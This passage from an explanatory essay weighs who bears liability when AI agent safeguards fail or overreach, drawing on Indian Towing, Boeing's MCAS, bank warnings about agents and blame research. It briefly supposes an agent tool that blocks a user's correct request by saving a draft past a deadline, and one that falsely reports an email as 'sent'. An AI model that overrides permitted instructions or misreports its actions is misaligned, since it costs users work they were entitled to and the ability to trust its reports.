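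The US Supreme Court applied this idea to a lighthouse in *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955). A tug had run aground, allegedly because the light was out. The Coast Guard didn't have to operate a lighthouse there, but once sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it had failed.

Who is responsible when a trash bin fails depends a lot on what users believe it covers. After the PocketOS deletion, Abdelwahab wrote that "all deletes now soft delete for 48 hours", but the bin still didn't cover wiping a volume. A customer who read the announcement and then wiped a volume, expecting two days to undo it, would have a stronger case than PocketOS had that they relied on the bin.

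The doctrine covers only physical harm to people and property, and courts may not count lost data as physical harm. A user who never knew that the bin existed also can't have relied on it. A developer would still gain little by keeping quiet about a protection, since a user who doesn't know about it is less likely to recover the file and more likely to have a loss to sue over.

It is safer to describe the protection's limits exactly: "This bin keeps deleted files for 30 days. It doesn't keep files you overwrite." A developer should also tell users before withdrawing a protection, because some will have stopped making their own copies.

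Developers also take a legal risk if they leave the protection out. A competitor's tool that keeps deleted files in a recycle bin is evidence that a safer design was feasible, and under the EU's rules, common practice may shape what the public is entitled to expect. As more agent tools keep deleted files, a tool that erases them immediately will be harder to defend. On balance, developers have more legal reason to worry about exaggerating a protection than about including one.

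Regulators can also punish a company for a protection that exists but is badly set, as the fines on Citigroup show.

### When the protection itself does the harm

The best-known protective function that its users hadn't heard of is MCAS, software that Boeing added to the 737 MAX. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it handle differently when its nose pointed steeply upwards. MCAS automatically pushed the nose down in that situation. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and Boeing didn't describe it in the pilots' manual.

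In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to pull it up. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing then told pilots about MCAS. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew facing the same fault switched off the motor that MCAS was using, but couldn't move the tail surface by hand at that speed. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the US aviation regulator.

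An unsent email is trivial compared with a plane crash, but the second 737 MAX crash shows that disclosing an automatic override isn't enough to make it safe. The Ethiopian pilots knew about MCAS and still couldn't keep it from acting. Boeing's later redesign compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and never pushes the nose down with more force than the pilots can counter. An agent's user likewise needs to be able to stop a mistaken protection soon enough to prevent harm.

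The law treats the two kinds of failure unequally. Suppose a woman tells her agent to send a notice cancelling her gym contract on the last possible day. The tool saves a draft instead of sending it, the deadline passes, and she owes another year's fees. Her loss is purely financial, so the EU's product liability rules don't cover it, although they would cover the loss of the man's wedding photos. A safeguard that delays medical treatment, like the prescription block in Philadelphia, can injure someone, in which case product liability rules may apply.

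The woman might have a claim under her contract with the developer, or under consumer law, if the product promised to send email. Her case is stronger if the tool reported "sent", because she relied on a false statement, and weaker if it clearly showed that the message was a draft in time for her to send it herself. The tool did the same thing to her email in both cases, so liability may well depend on what the developer told her.

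This imbalance favours caution in consumer products. A developer who worries only about product liability will prefer ten undelivered emails to one destroyed photo album, even if users would choose differently. The EU's rules exclude business users' data, so for these users both kinds of claim depend largely on the contract.

### What contracts leave to the user

Software companies commonly supply their products "as is" and limit damages to roughly what the customer has paid. Under such terms, a firm that pays $20 a month for an agent can't expect its supplier to cover a lost database. Courts often enforce these limits between businesses. In the EU, a manufacturer can't use them against a person with a product liability claim, but they can still apply to losses that such a claim doesn't cover.

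On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the resulting losses, according to ActuIA. By late November, Citi and Bank of America had also warned customers that they could be liable for an agent's mistakes, as Hindustan Times reported in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026).

The warnings build on a US rule that a customer who gives someone the means to use her account is generally liable for the payments that person makes, until she tells the bank to stop them. It is unsettled whether an AI agent counts as such a person. If it does, a customer whose agent pays the wrong company will have trouble recovering the money from her bank, and a spending cap in the agent's payment tool may be the only limit on her loss.

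*‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan’s chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them. This protection prevents some thefts and mistaken payments. It also stops customers who trust their agent from having it pay the electricity bill, and the bank does not compensate them for the inconvenience.

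### Whom people blame

The public doesn't follow these rules closely when assigning blame. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In the cases most relevant here, a human and a machine shared control, one as the main driver and the other able to step in. When only one of them made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human.

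A failed protective default often involves two mistakes: the user or her agent does something wrong, and the safeguard doesn't catch it. If people judge software as they judged these cars, they will tend to blame the user and put little blame on the safeguard's maker. When a safeguard spoils a correct request, the only mistake is the safeguard's, so people will probably blame it. A developer who cares mainly about reputation might therefore choose too little protection, which is the opposite of what the EU's product rules encourage.

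The comparison is loose, because the participants judged road deaths, not lost files, and a deletion like PocketOS's involves several companies as well as a machine. Many of Crane's critics did focus on what he could have done differently, but they were programmers who chose to comment, so their reaction is weak evidence of what most people would think.

A confirmation prompt may make it even easier to blame the user, because it records that she clicked "yes". That record is poor evidence that she understood the risk, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this position, in which a person takes the blame for an automated system she had little control over, just as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.
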